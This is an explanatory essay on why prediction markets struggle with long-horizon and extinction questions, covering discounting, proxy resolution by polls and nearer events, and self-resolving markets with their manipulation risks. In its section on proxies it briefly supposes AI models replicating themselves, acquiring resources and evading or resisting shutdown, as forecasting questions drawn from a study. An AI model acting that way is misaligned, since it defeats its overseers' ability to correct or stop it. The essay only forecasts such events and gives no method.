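A few cents of error hardly matter in a market that lasts a year. Over longer periods the error can swallow the whole price. At 4% real interest, a dollar payable in 2100, 74 years from now, is worth 1/1.04⁷⁴, or about 5.5 cents. (That supposes the payout rises with inflation. With 2% inflation and an ordinary dollar, it is worth about 1.3 cents.)

Suppose "Yes" is trading at 90 cents on a claim about the year 2100 that a trader knows is false. "No" costs 10 cents but is worth only 5.5 cents to her, so buying it would lose her money even though she is right. She will not buy "No" until "Yes" costs more than 94.5 cents. Below that price, she has no financial reason to correct the error, however large it is.

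Delay also stops people from trading when they disagree. Let d be today's value of a dollar at settlement. Someone who gives the event probability p will pay at most dp for "Yes", and someone who gives it a lower probability s will pay at most d(1 − s) for "No". The pair costs $1, so these two can trade only if

d(1 + p − s) ≥ 1, or p − s ≥ 1/d − 1.

| Wait, at 4% interest | Most that a sure "No" is worth today | Smallest disagreement that allows a trade |
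|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 96.2 cents | 4 percentage points |
| 5 years | 82.2 cents | 22 points |
| 10 years | 67.6 cents | 48 points |
| 17 years | 51.3 cents | 95 points |
| 74 years | 5.5 cents | none is large enough |

If the payout is more than about 18 years away, two people would not together pay the dollar that a pair of "Yes" and "No" shares costs, however strongly they disagreed. For a question about 2100, two people who were each certain that the other was wrong would together offer 11 cents. Anyone who did buy would be hoping to resell, as some buyers of "Yes" in the Jesus market apparently were, or buying for fun.

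### Paying for the delay

The most direct remedy is to pay interest on the stakes. One of Neyman's readers proposed that exchanges invest traders' money in Treasury bills and give the winner the stakes plus the earnings. If the stakes on the 2100 question earn 4% in real terms, a winning share pays $18.22 instead of $1. That payout is worth a dollar today, so the certain trader is again willing to push the price of "Yes" down to zero.

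Over such a long period, the exchange's interest rate has to match the return on equally safe investments almost exactly. If the exchange pays i and those investments pay r, a trader who is certain of "No" will pay at most ((1 + i)/(1 + r))ⁿ dollars for it when the wait is n years. With 3% on the exchange and 4% elsewhere, that limit is 49 cents over 74 years, so the trader would not bet against "Yes" unless its price rose above 51 cents. A 1% chance each year that the exchange collapses or loses the money lowers the limit about as much. Interest can therefore compensate fairly well for a five-year wait, but a market on 2100 also needs an institution that traders expect to survive until then.

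Another reader blamed the rule that the prices of "Yes" and "No" must add up to $1. Without that rule, a pair of shares payable in 2100 could sell for 5.5 cents, with "No" at 4.4 cents and "Yes" at 1.1 cents. "Yes" would then be a fifth of the total, implying a probability of 20%. This is the same remedy, because the issuer must invest the 5.5 cents at 4% to have a dollar ready in 2100.

Some readers would rather hold the stakes in shares, such as an S&P 500 index fund. Investors who expect shares to beat bonds would then give up less by betting. But this brings back the unequal weights that spoil a scoring rule. Suppose a technology has a 50% chance of arriving, and share prices will triple if it does and stay flat if it doesn't. A winning "Yes" bet settled in shares would be worth three times as many dollars as a winning "No" bet, so a trader who wants the most dollars on average will value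 "Yes" at 1.5/(1.5 + 0.5), or 75% of a share. The reader who wanted markets in both shares and bonds thought a gap between their odds on advanced AI would be fascinating. The gap might mainly reflect what traders expected AI to do to share prices.

A trader who can borrow against her "No" shares does not need to sell them when a better bet comes along, so buyers of "Yes" can no longer profit from her shortage of cash. Neyman mentions that Manifold, a forecasting site that uses play money, has experimented with such loans for roughly this purpose, and he thinks they are much safer with play money than with real money. A lender of real money loses if the "impossible" event happens, and also has to earn interest. A "No" share on the 2100 question will pay a dollar at most, so a lender who wants 4% a year can lend no more than 5.5 cents against it. A site that issues its own currency can lend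 more because it gives up nothing by waiting.

On Long Bets, a project of the Long Now Foundation, both sides hand over their stakes at the start, and the money eventually goes to a charity the winner has chosen instead of to the winner. Someone who meant to give the money away anyway loses little by waiting. This suits a public wager between two named people, but it gives nobody a financial reason to spend months on research and produces no price that others can correct.

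Commercial exchanges may have little reason to solve the problem with long-horizon questions. *Mantic Monday*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says there are potential solutions, but asks why anyone would bother with them when sports betting is so profitable.

### Interest on an extinction bet

None of these remedies helps with extinction, and paying interest makes the price less informative. Traders on an extinction question have a reason to bet on "No" whatever they believe, but a long wait for the payout discourages them. If the exchange pays as much interest as government bonds, they lose nothing by waiting and can push the price of "Yes" down to zero.

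A bet settled in shares has the same flaw, since the shares would also be worthless if Jesus returned. A loan against "No" shares only gives traders more money to buy them. A donation to charity would not work either, because no charity would be left to receive it.

The market on Jesus may have this problem too. Iowa PBS's *What prediction markets don't want you to know* says that raptured believers would leave their winnings behind, and one of Neyman's readers expected people to stop using money altogether. If so, even a trader who was certain of the Second Coming would have no reason to hold "Yes" until it happened. He would need to receive the payout beforehand, as Yudkowsky received Caplan's $100.

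## Extinction questions settled by a later poll or a nearer event

An organiser who cannot settle a question on extinction itself can settle it on something that survivors will be able to observe. Isaac King plans to settle *If humanity survives to 2100*, his play-money market on Manifold, with a poll. In 2100 he will ask experts what probability was correct, as of 2023, for AI causing human extinction or a worse fate before 2075. He will poll philosophers, AI professionals, superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments), superintelligences and any other experts. A share will be worth the percentage they name. If King has died, whoever is in charge should run the poll as nearly as possible as he would have. The price has stood at 38%, with only 17 traders.

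This is *proxy resolution*, settling a question by something observable that stands in for the real outcome. The proxy can be a later opinion, as here, or an earlier event, such as an alarming result in a safety test. Traders then earn money by forecasting the proxy, so the price is informative about extinction only if the proxy is closely connected to it.

### What surviving judges would say

Traders in this market, as in any other, consider only the outcomes in which they survive to be paid. They therefore report the proxy's expected value given that somebody observes it.

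That average is too low even if the experts are wise and honest. Suppose the risk of extinction was either 2% or 50%, and the evidence in 2023 made the two equally likely, so the right forecast was 26%. Suppose the surviving experts have since learned which figure was true. Out of 200 possible histories, 100 had a risk of 2%, and 98 of these have survivors. The other 100 had a risk of 50%, and 50 of these have survivors. The experts will answer 2% in 98 of the 148 surviving histories and 50% in the other 50, so their average answer is 18.2%. A trader who knows this should sell at any price above 18.2%, even though she believes the risk is 26%.

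In general, each possible risk r counts in proportion to 1 − r, the chance that someone survives to report it. If the possible risks have mean μ and variance σ², the expected verdict given survival is

μ − σ²/(1 − μ).

In the example μ is 0.26 and σ² is 0.0576, so the expected verdict is 0.0576/0.74, or 7.8 percentage points, below the right forecast. If everybody in 2023 had known that the risk was exactly 26%, the experts would have nothing to learn and there would be no bias. The bias is also tiny when all the possible risks are small. With equal chances of 0.1% and 5%, the right forecast is 2.55% and the expected verdict is about 2.49%. The bias matters most to forecasters who think the risk may be very high but are unsure.

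The bias also depends on what the experts take "correct" to mean. In the example, 26% was the best estimate anyone could have made in 2023, while the actual risk was 2% or 50%. If the experts grade the estimate, they will answer 26% in every surviving history and there will be no bias. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses a die to show that two reasonable answers can differ widely. One side has a star, and three others may have one. Someone might answer 1/6 when asked how confident to be that a star will come up, and 4/6 when asked whether one could. CSET argues that most uncertainty about AI risk comes from this sort of ignorance and not from randomness. A judge who later inspects the die and finds three stars will be tempted to say 3/6, which nobody could have known beforehand.

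A commenter on King's market also expected enormous hindsight bias, since people who know that a disaster didn't happen tend to think it was never likely. If the experts in the example take a third off the true risk, their average answer falls to about 12%. Someone pointed out in reply that people have estimated the danger of the Cuban Missile Crisis without such a bias. But historians of that crisis can study what each government ordered and how close it came to firing, whereas survival alone would be very weak evidence. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* compares two forecasts of extinction from AI, 0.4% from superforecasters and 3% from specialists, and discusses who was right if AI hasn't killed us by 2100. The forecasts gave survival a 99.6% and a 97% chance, so survival would favour the superforecasters by a ratio of only 1.03 to 1, and King's experts would need other evidence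 to decide.

The commenter added that if general AI always kills everyone, only people who never built it will answer the poll. The reply was that few people think harmless general AI is impossible. The worry still applies in a weaker form, because the more dangerous general AI is, the less experience of it survivors are likely to have.

### Polls before the danger

An organiser can avoid most of the survival bias by holding the poll soon. Reciprocal scoring goes further and pays forecasters for predicting what another group thinks now. Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024) is a market on the next survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The survey asks respondents to imagine that high-level machine intelligence exists and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, such as human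 extinction. In 2022 the median for the worst outcome was 5%. Traders bet on whether the next median will be higher, and the price has stood at 69%.

A trader's own estimate of the risk hardly matters in this market. Someone who thinks it is 40% should still bet on "No" if she expects the respondents to say 5% again. One trader bet on "No" for that reason. In the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the median had stayed at exactly 5% and the mean had fallen from 14% to 9%, although AI had advanced greatly since the previous survey. The trader thought people write 5% when they mean a small but not negligible chance.

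The result also depends on which survey question is used. According to another comment, the median answer to a separate question in the same surveys, about humans losing control of AI, has been 10% every time. Traders also argued over which survey counts as the next one. In March 2026 the market's creator decided to wait for the results of the 2024 survey, which AI Impacts had still not published.

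A similar market, Manifold's *ML researchers' median probability of existential risk from AI*, was to settle on the latest survey from a major machine-learning conference by June 2025. Traders expected a median of 23%, more than four times the AI Impacts figure. One Manifold user complained that such a survey would overstate researchers' fears. Its respondents were interested in safety and had chosen to reply, and its lowest category ran from 0% to 20%. About half of them picked that category and were counted as 10%, though the user suspected that most meant something near zero. If so, 23% could forecast the survey result accurately and still be a poor estimate of what researchers believe.

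Another trader noted that bets on a survey's exact result also pay little for the money committed if the plausible answers run from 5% to 35%. If a share pays one cent for each percentage point in the result, a buyer at 23 cents can gain at most 12 cents, and a seller must put up 77 cents to gain at most 18. The trader suggested betting instead on whether the result falls above or below a set threshold, as the AI Impacts market does. Winners then receive a full dollar per share, but the price shows only the chance of crossing the threshold.

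In Manifold's *What will be the P(doom) of these individuals*, traders forecast the probability of doom that named people will state when another Manifold market's forecast first puts superintelligence less than a year away. That is almost as late as the poll can safely be held. By then these people should know much more than anyone does today, and most of them should still be alive. Any who have died or won't answer may be left out. But if superintelligence arrives with no warning, the poll never happens, so a trader should ignore those scenarios in her forecast, even though they may well be the most dangerous.

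The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments and expert surveys, uses agreement on a panel to settle questions. One of them is whether most of its panel of AI experts will come to agree that general AI exists. A poll suits this question better than extinction, because people already dispute what counts as general AI and going by the majority view of specialists is a reasonable way to decide. But the survey can only be completed if people survive, and this affects the forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives general AI a 60% chance of arriving by some date, and thinks that in a quarter of those cases nobody will live to complete the survey. If the panel recognises general AI in the remaining cases, her best forecast of a "yes" is 0.45/0.85, or 53%.

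Readers can also mistake a forecast of what a panel will say for a forecast of what will happen. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that the state of AI most resembled a scenario of rapid progress. The average answer was 23%. According to comments under the Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, its report first gave this figure as the probability of the rapid scenario, and the Institute restored the original wording after criticism from a forum user called titotal. The expected share equals the probability if there is a 23% chance that every panelist picks the rapid scenario and a 77% chance that none does. But the expected share is also 23% if the panel is certain to split 23 to 77, and then the rapid scenario has no chance of winning a majority.

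### The search for informative nearer events

A market could use a smaller disaster as a proxy for extinction, because the winners could still collect. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* reports that Metaculus forecasters gave a 50% chance that, if AI caused an extreme disaster, it would wipe out most of humanity, with lower and upper quantiles of 15% and 87.5%. Their disagreement would carry over into any estimate of extinction drawn from such a market.

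Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), looked for better proxies. Over eight weeks in 2023 they brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The participants read background material, argued on a forum and talked in pairs on video calls. They looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would most change their beliefs about an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Participants and organisers collected about 250 ideas and turned the best into forecasting questions.

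The median forecast fell from 25% to 20% among worried participants and rose from 0.1% to 0.12% among sceptics. Some who changed their minds credited the news rather than the discussions. People often keep their views after such discussions, though not always. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had worked with their opponents, found that about 34% reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. Rosenberg and colleagues paid their participants by the hour, so their study provides evidence on how much can be learned from nearer questions, but not on whether rewards on those questions improve forecasts.

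For each question, participants gave the chance of a "yes" and the chance of catastrophe if the answer was "yes". The researchers then worked out the chance of catastrophe after a "no", since the two must average to the participant's overall forecast. From these numbers they calculated the *value of information*, which is how much a forecaster expects her logarithmic score on the catastrophe question to improve once she knows the answer to the nearer one. Let p be her present forecast, c the chance of a "yes", and p₁ and p₀ her forecasts after a "yes" and a "no". The value is

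c·D(p₁, p) + (1 − c)·D(p₀, p),

where

D(x, p) = x ln(x/p) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − p)).

D is the score she would expect to lose by continuing to report p when her forecast should be x.

A forecaster might put the risk of catastrophe at 20% and the chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030 at 35%. She would raise her catastrophe forecast to 28% after a "yes" on the AI question and lower it to 15.7% after a "no". D is 0.0184 in the first case and 0.0061 in the second, so the question is worth 0.35 × 0.0184 + 0.65 × 0.0061, or 0.0104. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.500. The AI question gives her about 2% of that, which is comparable to the worried group's better questions.

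When the researchers picked out each participant's best question, its median value was 5.3% of that of a perfect answer among the worried participants and 9.5% among the sceptics. Many popular topics had a median value of zero in both groups, including whether American economic growth would average 4% until 2030 and whether the government would require tests of AI systems before release.

The most valuable question for each group was another poll. The worried participants most wanted to know whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. The sceptics most wanted to know whether the median superforecaster would put the risk at 5% or more. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason these questions ranked highest is that a change of mind among trusted people would signal surprising new evidence. That is a sensible reason to care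 about the polls, but a market on either one would have the same weaknesses as the market on AI Impacts.

### How much of the gap a question can close

The researchers also looked for questions whose answers would bring the two sides closer together. The best was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade shutdown. METR, formerly ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a worried participant, 49 would expect this question to narrow their disagreement more than any other.

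Rosenberg and colleagues work through one pair, under the pseudonyms Blake and Yael.

| | Chance of the finding | Risk now | Risk after the finding | Risk if there is none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake, a sceptic | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael, worried | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

The two are 22.7 points apart. They would be about 30.3 points apart after the finding and 19.2 without it. To weight these gaps, the researchers combined the two probabilities of the finding into one, 22%, by taking the geometric mean of the odds. A plain weighted average gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points. Using their own measure, which is based on logarithmic scores, the researchers calculate a reduction of 5.35%, which they translate into a gap of 21.48 points.

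Even this small reduction depends on using the combined chance of the finding. Yael thinks she has a 31.5% chance of raising her forecast and a 68.5% chance of lowering it, and the expected changes cancel, as they must for any consistent forecaster. She therefore expects to end up no closer to Blake on average. The gap shrinks only because the combined chance is about 9 points lower than hers. The two possible answers would leave her forecast 11 points apart, and 9% of 11 points is the one-point reduction. The question therefore brings their forecasts closer if Yael is wrong about how soon such abilities will appear.

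The sceptics had even less room to change their estimates. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising that estimate above 1%. The Forecasting Research Institute notes in its summary that if one question could settle a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already. The 5% figure therefore partly follows from this arithmetic and does not prove that the participants searched badly. The researchers acknowledge that they may have missed better questions, and that events before 2030 may provide little evidence about the rest of the century.

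Participants in this study had to guess how they would react to news, whereas *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) measured reactions directly, using market prices. It gave eight language models 293 Polymarket questions and had each model propose a nearer question for each one that would be answered within a 30-day window. It then used the same function D to compare the original question's average price in the 24 hours before that answer with its average in the 24 hours after. The best models only narrowly beat a baseline that used random times, which suggests that informative nearer events are hard to find even for ordinary political and economic questions. The method also needs a trustworthy price on the original question, which no market can provide for extinction.

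### When the proxy and the target separate

A proxy may come true for reasons unrelated to extinction, or mean different things to different people. Some worried participants said a positive finding from METR would make them less afraid, because testers would have caught the danger in time. A sceptic objected that models might only barely have the three abilities. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued that one version of the shutdown condition would be much harder to meet than the others for models that need specialised hardware, since the equivalent human feat would take a team of engineers. Rosenberg and colleagues credit Alex Lawsen with a related explanation for why beliefs changed little. When people are told that an AI has resisted being switched off, those who fear AI imagine it defying a powerful government, while others imagine a case that meets the criteria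 only on a technicality.

Defenders of proxies can answer that a market need not supply the whole forecast. Traders would bet on the finding, and readers would add their own judgment of what it implies about catastrophe. If everyone accepted a market price of 22% for the finding, Yael would put the risk at 21.8% and Blake would stay at 0.2%. This answer is correct, but the market would settle only the least important part of Yael and Blake's dispute, and neither would be paid for being right about what the finding implies about catastrophe.

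Several proxies together should track extinction risk better than one, because whatever makes one of them misleading may not affect the others. Rosenberg and colleagues could not test this because they never asked participants what they would believe after several surprises at once. *AI Doom Markets* lists many real markets on nearer events, including two on whether a state will use military force to slow AI development, but by its own account many of them have little money in them.

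The alternative is to offer no reward and ask forecasters to be honest, which Metaculus does for extinction questions, according to a comment written on its behalf on Astral Codex Ten. The blog's author defends this approach for people with good records, and adds that when the risks are this low, hardly anyone would bother to distort an answer for a tiny gain in money or reputation. A proxy at least gives forecasters a reason to do research, but only on questions relevant to the proxy.

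Proxies could also help indirectly, by showing whose judgment to trust. Most of the study's questions will have answers in 2030, and the two groups often disagreed about them. The median worried participant gave METR's finding a 25% chance, and the median sceptic gave it 1%. The Institute leaves open how much a good record on AI up to 2030 should count in favour of someone's forecast for 2100. In the 2022 tournament that preceded the study, specialists and superforecasters often agreed about the near future of AI but disagreed about extinction, so an accurate short-term forecast is compatible with either view of the long-term risk.

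## Markets that pay out their own closing price

A market that settles on a poll or a safety test can't pay out until the result is in. Michael Abramowicz, a law professor at George Washington University, proposed markets that settle only on their own later prices in *Predictocracy*, a book on using prediction markets to make public and private decisions. Such a market on human extinction by 2100 could open on Monday and close on Friday. If the price on Friday is 12%, each "Yes" share pays 12 cents and each "No" share pays 88 cents.

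Traders collect their payouts while they are alive and money still has value. The method would work just as well for forecasts about a bridge that the city has decided not to build. But the payout no longer depends on extinction, or on anything else outside the market, so something other than the payout has to keep the price connected to the question.

### What the payout rewards

Hanson's market scoring rule needs only a small change. The organiser enters the closing price c where the outcome, 1 or 0, would normally go. In the $100 market from earlier, someone who moves the forecast from q₀ to q then receives

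100 × [c ln(q/q₀) + (1 − c) ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀))].

The expected payment is highest when q equals the trader's expectation of the closing price c, so the formula still rewards honest forecasts, but of that price rather than of the event.

Ada had raised the forecast from 50% to 70%, and Ben had lowered it to 60%. With a closing price of 60%, Ada owes 24 cents and Ben receives $2.26. Ben benefits from trading last. If a third trader had raised the price to 95% a second before the close, she would have received $33.26, whatever she knew about the event. An organiser therefore has to keep the closing time secret.

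Abramowicz (2008), in a series of law blog posts titled *Michael Abramowicz, Guest-Blogging*, argued that paying traders according to later forecasts gives them a reason to publish their evidence. In his "deliberative market", a trader's profit depends on the market's forecast some time after her trade, so she can make money only if other people have adopted her view by then. Chris Hibbert, who develops prediction market software, replied that people who are sure of their views but doubt that they can persuade others in time may stay away. *From Prediction Markets to Interpretable Collective Intelligence* (Osipov and Osipov, 2022) outlines a self-resolving market with play money that would also reward experts for exchanging information.

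The book's most ambitious proposal, the normative market, does base its payouts on something outside the market. Traders forecast what a randomly selected member of some group would decide after hearing detailed arguments. A random draw picks perhaps one question in ten for evaluation, and the organiser returns everyone's money on the rest. Traders can therefore earn money only by forecasting the evaluator's decision. Hanson objected in *Futarchy vs. Predictocracy* that people can be nearly as deluded about a past policy as about a future one. Still, because the evaluator has to study the question, traders have a reason to study it too.

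A market that pays its own closing price has no evaluator. *Predictocracy (part 2)* (2008), Peter McCluskey's review of the book on his blog Bayesian Investor, calls the idea of markets predicting markets, with no observed result at the end, "bizarre".

### Six traders and ten urns

Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018), in *Self-Resolving Information Markets*, nevertheless gave a reason to expect sensible prices. Traders in such a market have to guess what the other traders will do. The question is the only thing they can all be sure they share, so the researchers expected traders to adopt a convention of simply answering it. The researchers called this the "face value" hypothesis. They knew of only one earlier experiment on the subject, and its results were confidential for national security reasons.

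They ran their own markets in July 2017 with four students in Canterbury and two professionals in Melbourne. In each of ten rounds, they filled a virtual urn with black and white balls and asked for the probability of drawing a black one. They split the six people at random into two markets of three. One market paid according to the true share of black balls, and the other according to its own closing price. A label on the screen showed traders which kind they were in.

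Once a minute, up to five times, the traders learned the colour of a ball drawn at random from the urn. They had 1,000 points to bet each round and could base their bets on the draws and on what they inferred from other people's bets. Each market closed at a random moment between one and two minutes after the last draw, but the traders did not know this range. Each participant started with £10 and gained or lost £1 for every 100 points won or lost.

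| Round | Black balls in the urn | Ordinary market's closing price | Self-resolving market's closing price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 22% | 23% |
| 2 | 81% | 86% | 95% |
| 3 | 22% | 28% | 10% |
| 4 | 7% | 2% | 10% |
| 5 | 14% | 19% | 2% |
| 6 | 39% | 24% | 30% |
| 7 | 66% | 88% | 75% |
| 8 | 75% | 80% | 70% |
| 9 | 28% | 72% | 24% |
| 10 | 90% | 93% | 98% |

Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams measured similarity by subtracting the squared gap between the two closing prices from 1. The average score was 0.966, but even two prices 30 points apart would score 0.91. The average gap was 13.6 points, or 9.7 without round 9. A more informative check is to compare each self-resolving price with the ordinary prices from the other nine urns. The average score then drops to about 0.74, so the self-resolving prices did follow the contents of the urns.

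The self-resolving markets were also more accurate on average, with a mean squared error of 0.012 against 0.033 for the ordinary markets. Nearly all of this difference comes from round 9, in which the ordinary market closed at 72% although only 28% of the balls were black. Without that round, the errors are 0.013 and 0.014. The ordinary market came closer to the truth in six of the ten rounds, so the experiment gives no reason to think that self-resolution improves accuracy.

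Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams say that twenty markets are too few to detect a real difference between the two kinds. They also worried that the traders had not understood the rules. When they telephoned the participants two days later, four of the six could explain how the payouts differed. One of the four reported using the same strategy in both kinds of market, because it wasn't clear what else anyone could do except follow the draws and assume the others were doing the same.

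The instructions may have encouraged this. Traders in the self-resolving markets read that the price represented "the market's judgment" on the chance of a black ball, in light of the draws. The researchers think it would be good news if such a mild prompt were enough. But traders also moved at random between the two kinds of market, and may have carried habits from one to the other. People who had only traded in self-resolving markets might behave differently.

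A later experiment supports the main result. In a second paper, *Self-resolving Information Markets*, Ahlstrom-Vij found that prices in matching ordinary and self-resolving markets were significantly more correlated than prices in randomly paired ones, and that the two kinds of market were practically equivalent in accuracy.

### Keynes's beauty contest

The usual worry about such markets goes back to Keynes's *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), which compares professional investment to a newspaper competition in which readers choose the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs. The prize goes to the reader whose choice comes closest to all competitors' average choice. A reader who wants to win ignores her own taste and picks the faces she thinks the others will pick. Since they are doing the same, she ends up guessing what average opinion expects average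 opinion to be. Economists call a belief about what others believe, or about what they believe others believe, a *higher-order belief*.

Keynes thought that investors reason this way because they can resell their shares. He wrote that it is not sensible for someone to pay 25 for an investment they believe is worth 30 if they also believe that the market will value it at 20 in three months. An investor could ignore the market and keep the share for its earnings, and Keynes accepted that some serious-minded people do. He thought that they worked harder, ran greater risks and needed more money than people who tried to outguess the crowd.

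In a self-resolving market nobody has even this option, because a share pays only its closing price. Some buyers of "Yes" in the Jesus market also hoped to profit by reselling, but that market was due to settle on the facts on a set date.

When traders can profit only by resale, the price can hold at any level they expect it to keep. Suppose every trader expects the market on extinction to close at 40%. Each of them does best by moving the price to 40% and leaving it there, so the market closes at 40%. The same would happen if they all expected 4% or 90%. Game theorists call this an *uninformative equilibrium*, a stable outcome in which everyone gives the same answer whatever they know. A trader who discovers that the true risk is 1% can't profit from the discovery unless she expects other people to act on it before the close.

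Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams reply that stock markets also pay people according to later prices, yet share prices reflect how companies are doing because investors treat good results as a reason for prices to rise. But a share can also pay dividends, and a buyer can take over the whole company and keep its profits, so a price far below the value of the business offers someone a profit that doesn't depend on resale. Nothing similar limits how far a self-resolving market's price can stray, which weakens the comparison. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams don't expect such markets to work exactly like stock markets.

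The face value hypothesis is more persuasive for urns than for extinction, because the draws were the only interesting thing the traders in the urn experiment knew. On extinction, a trader might expect others to settle on 50%, the opening price, or the 5% median from the surveys of AI researchers. Each of these is at least as easy to coordinate on as an honest estimate of the risk.

### How private knowledge drops out of a price

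Even traders who take the question seriously may produce a price that leaves out much of what they know. Allen, Morris and Shin (2006), in *Beauty Contests and Iterated Expectations in Asset Markets*, worked out how this happens. Suppose that everybody has seen a public estimate y of some unknown quantity θ, and that each person also has a private estimate x with an independent error. A person who weighs the two correctly arrives at

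(1 − k)y + kx,

where k is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the precision of the private evidence. In a large group the private errors cancel, so the average estimate is (1 − k)y + kθ.

Now let each person guess that average. She knows y exactly, but she has to estimate θ, and her best estimate of θ already leans towards y. When she puts that estimate into the formula, her private evidence gets a weight of k × k. Each further guess about the average guess multiplies the weight by k again. If the average estimate is the first-order belief and the average guess about it is the second-order belief, the n-th-order belief is

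(1 − kⁿ)y + kⁿθ.

Suppose the forecast in a well-known report is 50 cm of sea-level rise, the true figure is 100 cm, and k is 0.8.

| Order of belief, n | Weight on the truth | Average belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 90 cm |
| 2 | 0.64 | 82 cm |
| 5 | 0.33 | 66 cm |
| 10 | 0.11 | 55 cm |

These people expect 90 cm on average, but a price that reflects tenth-order beliefs is 55 cm, close to the report that most of them consider too low. Each person reasonably gives the report extra weight relative to her own view, because she knows that everyone else has read it. Allen and colleagues derive the formula for normally distributed quantities, but they cite a proof by Samet that beliefs of ever higher order approach the public estimate under any distribution. The proof requires a *common prior*, meaning that people would hold the same beliefs if they had the same information.

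The same arithmetic undermines honest forecasting in a self-resolving market. In the simplest version, everyone submits one number at the same moment and earns more the closer it is to the average. If the others give their private evidence a weight of w, a trader's best reply is to give hers a weight of kw. If k is 0.8 and the others forecast honestly, using a weight of 0.8, she should use 0.64. If the others do the same, she should use 0.51, and so on. Zero is the only weight that is a best reply to itself, and at that weight everyone submits the public estimate.

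A small chance of settling on the truth is only a partial remedy. Suppose the organiser uses the true answer one time in ten and the average forecast otherwise. The stable weight then satisfies w = 0.1k + 0.9kw, which gives 0.29 when k is 0.8. If the organiser instead returns the stakes in the other nine cases, as in Abramowicz's normative markets, traders have no reason to think about one another and the weight returns to 0.8. The refund therefore preserves much more private information than a payout at the closing price.

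Real traders trade at different times and learn from prices. Allen and colleagues' main model includes both features. In it, an asset eventually pays its true value, but each trader holds it for only one period. A trader therefore cares about the next price, which depends on the average expectation of the price after that. On average, prices start too close to the public estimate and approach the true value slowly. Until the last round of trading, they are further from the true value than the traders' average opinion is. The effect is weaker than the kⁿ formula implies, because each price reveals some of what earlier traders knew. It approaches the size the formula gives as traders become more averse to risk, because they then trade too cautiously for prices to reveal much.

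All of this happens in a market that eventually pays out the asset's true value. When Allen and colleagues let traders hold the asset until it pays, the extra bias towards the public estimate disappears in a two-period version with very noisy prices. Traders in a self-resolving market can't wait for a payout based on the true value.

The urns allow a rough test. The natural guess before the first draw is 50%, so if the self-resolving prices had left out private evidence, they should have stayed closer to 50% than the ordinary prices did. They closed an average of 34 points away from 50%, compared with 32 points for the ordinary markets, so there is no sign of the effect. But the traders were in groups of three, traded for about six minutes, watched each other's bets and had no published estimate to rely on. The theory predicts the largest distortion when there are many traders, a well-known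 public estimate and private evidence that is hard to infer from trades.

### Traders who know everything their predecessors knew

The distortion disappears if later traders know everything that earlier ones knew. Suppose a trader considers every mix of balls equally likely at the start and has since seen two black balls and one white. Her estimate is 60%. The next trader knows about these three draws and will see one more. He will say 67% if it is black, which has a 60% chance, and 50% if it is white, which has a 40% chance. His expected answer is 0.6 × 67 + 0.4 × 50, or 60%, the same as her own estimate. If she earns money by predicting his answer, she should report what she believes.

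If he knows nothing about her draws and sees only one ball of his own, he will say 67% after a black ball and 33% after a white one. His expected answer is about 53%, so she does best to report that.

The first case relies on the law of iterated expectations, under which nobody can expect new information to change her mind in a particular direction. The law holds for one person over time and for anyone who inherits that person's information. Allen and colleagues stress that it generally fails for the average opinion of a group whose members know different things.

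This makes Abramowicz's argument for publishing evidence more important than it first appears. Evidence that a trader publishes becomes part of the public estimate, which keeps its weight however many levels of beliefs about beliefs are involved. A market whose traders explained their bets would therefore come closer to the favourable case than one that showed only prices. But a trader who profits by persuading people does not need her evidence to be true. Srinivasan and colleagues built the same condition into their design, which stops at a random time and compares earlier forecasts with that of a better-informed participant.

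### Who gets paid for correcting a manipulator

McCluskey thought Abramowicz had overlooked manipulation, a "probably fatal flaw". He returned to the subject in 2024, in Bayesian Investor's *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets*. A manipulator can push the price to wherever he wants it to close, and no other trader can rely on being rewarded for pushing it back.

Suppose all the evidence on a question points to 30% and a manipulator raises the price to 90%. In an ordinary $100 market, he loses $103 on average and whoever returns the price to 30% gains the same amount, so he pays other people more to correct larger distortions. In a self-resolving market that closes at 90%, he gains $79. Anyone who moved the price back to 30% before he raised it again loses $79 on that trade.

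If the correction holds and the market closes at 30%, the payments are the same as in the ordinary market. A trader's best move therefore depends on the closing price she expects. If she considers closing prices of 30% and 90% equally likely, she does best to move the price to 60% and stop there, even though she is sure the right answer is 30%. If other traders notice that she stopped short of 30%, they will expect a higher closing price and correct even less.

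The face value convention can resist this for as long as people believe in it. If everyone is confident that other traders will push the price back to 30%, trading against the manipulator is profitable and he loses his money. But a single successful manipulation might destroy that confidence.

In the same series of posts, Abramowicz discussed manipulation, using the example of road builders who want a high forecast of traffic in 20 years. He argued that open attempts should fail, because if George Soros offered to risk $1 billion to prop up a candidate's price, hedge funds would gladly bet against him. He admitted that a hidden manipulator would partly succeed, because other traders would suspect that he knew something they didn't. Hedge funds would bet against Soros because the election would eventually show who was right. If the market paid out its own closing price, a fund would instead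 have to consider whether it could outspend him until the close.

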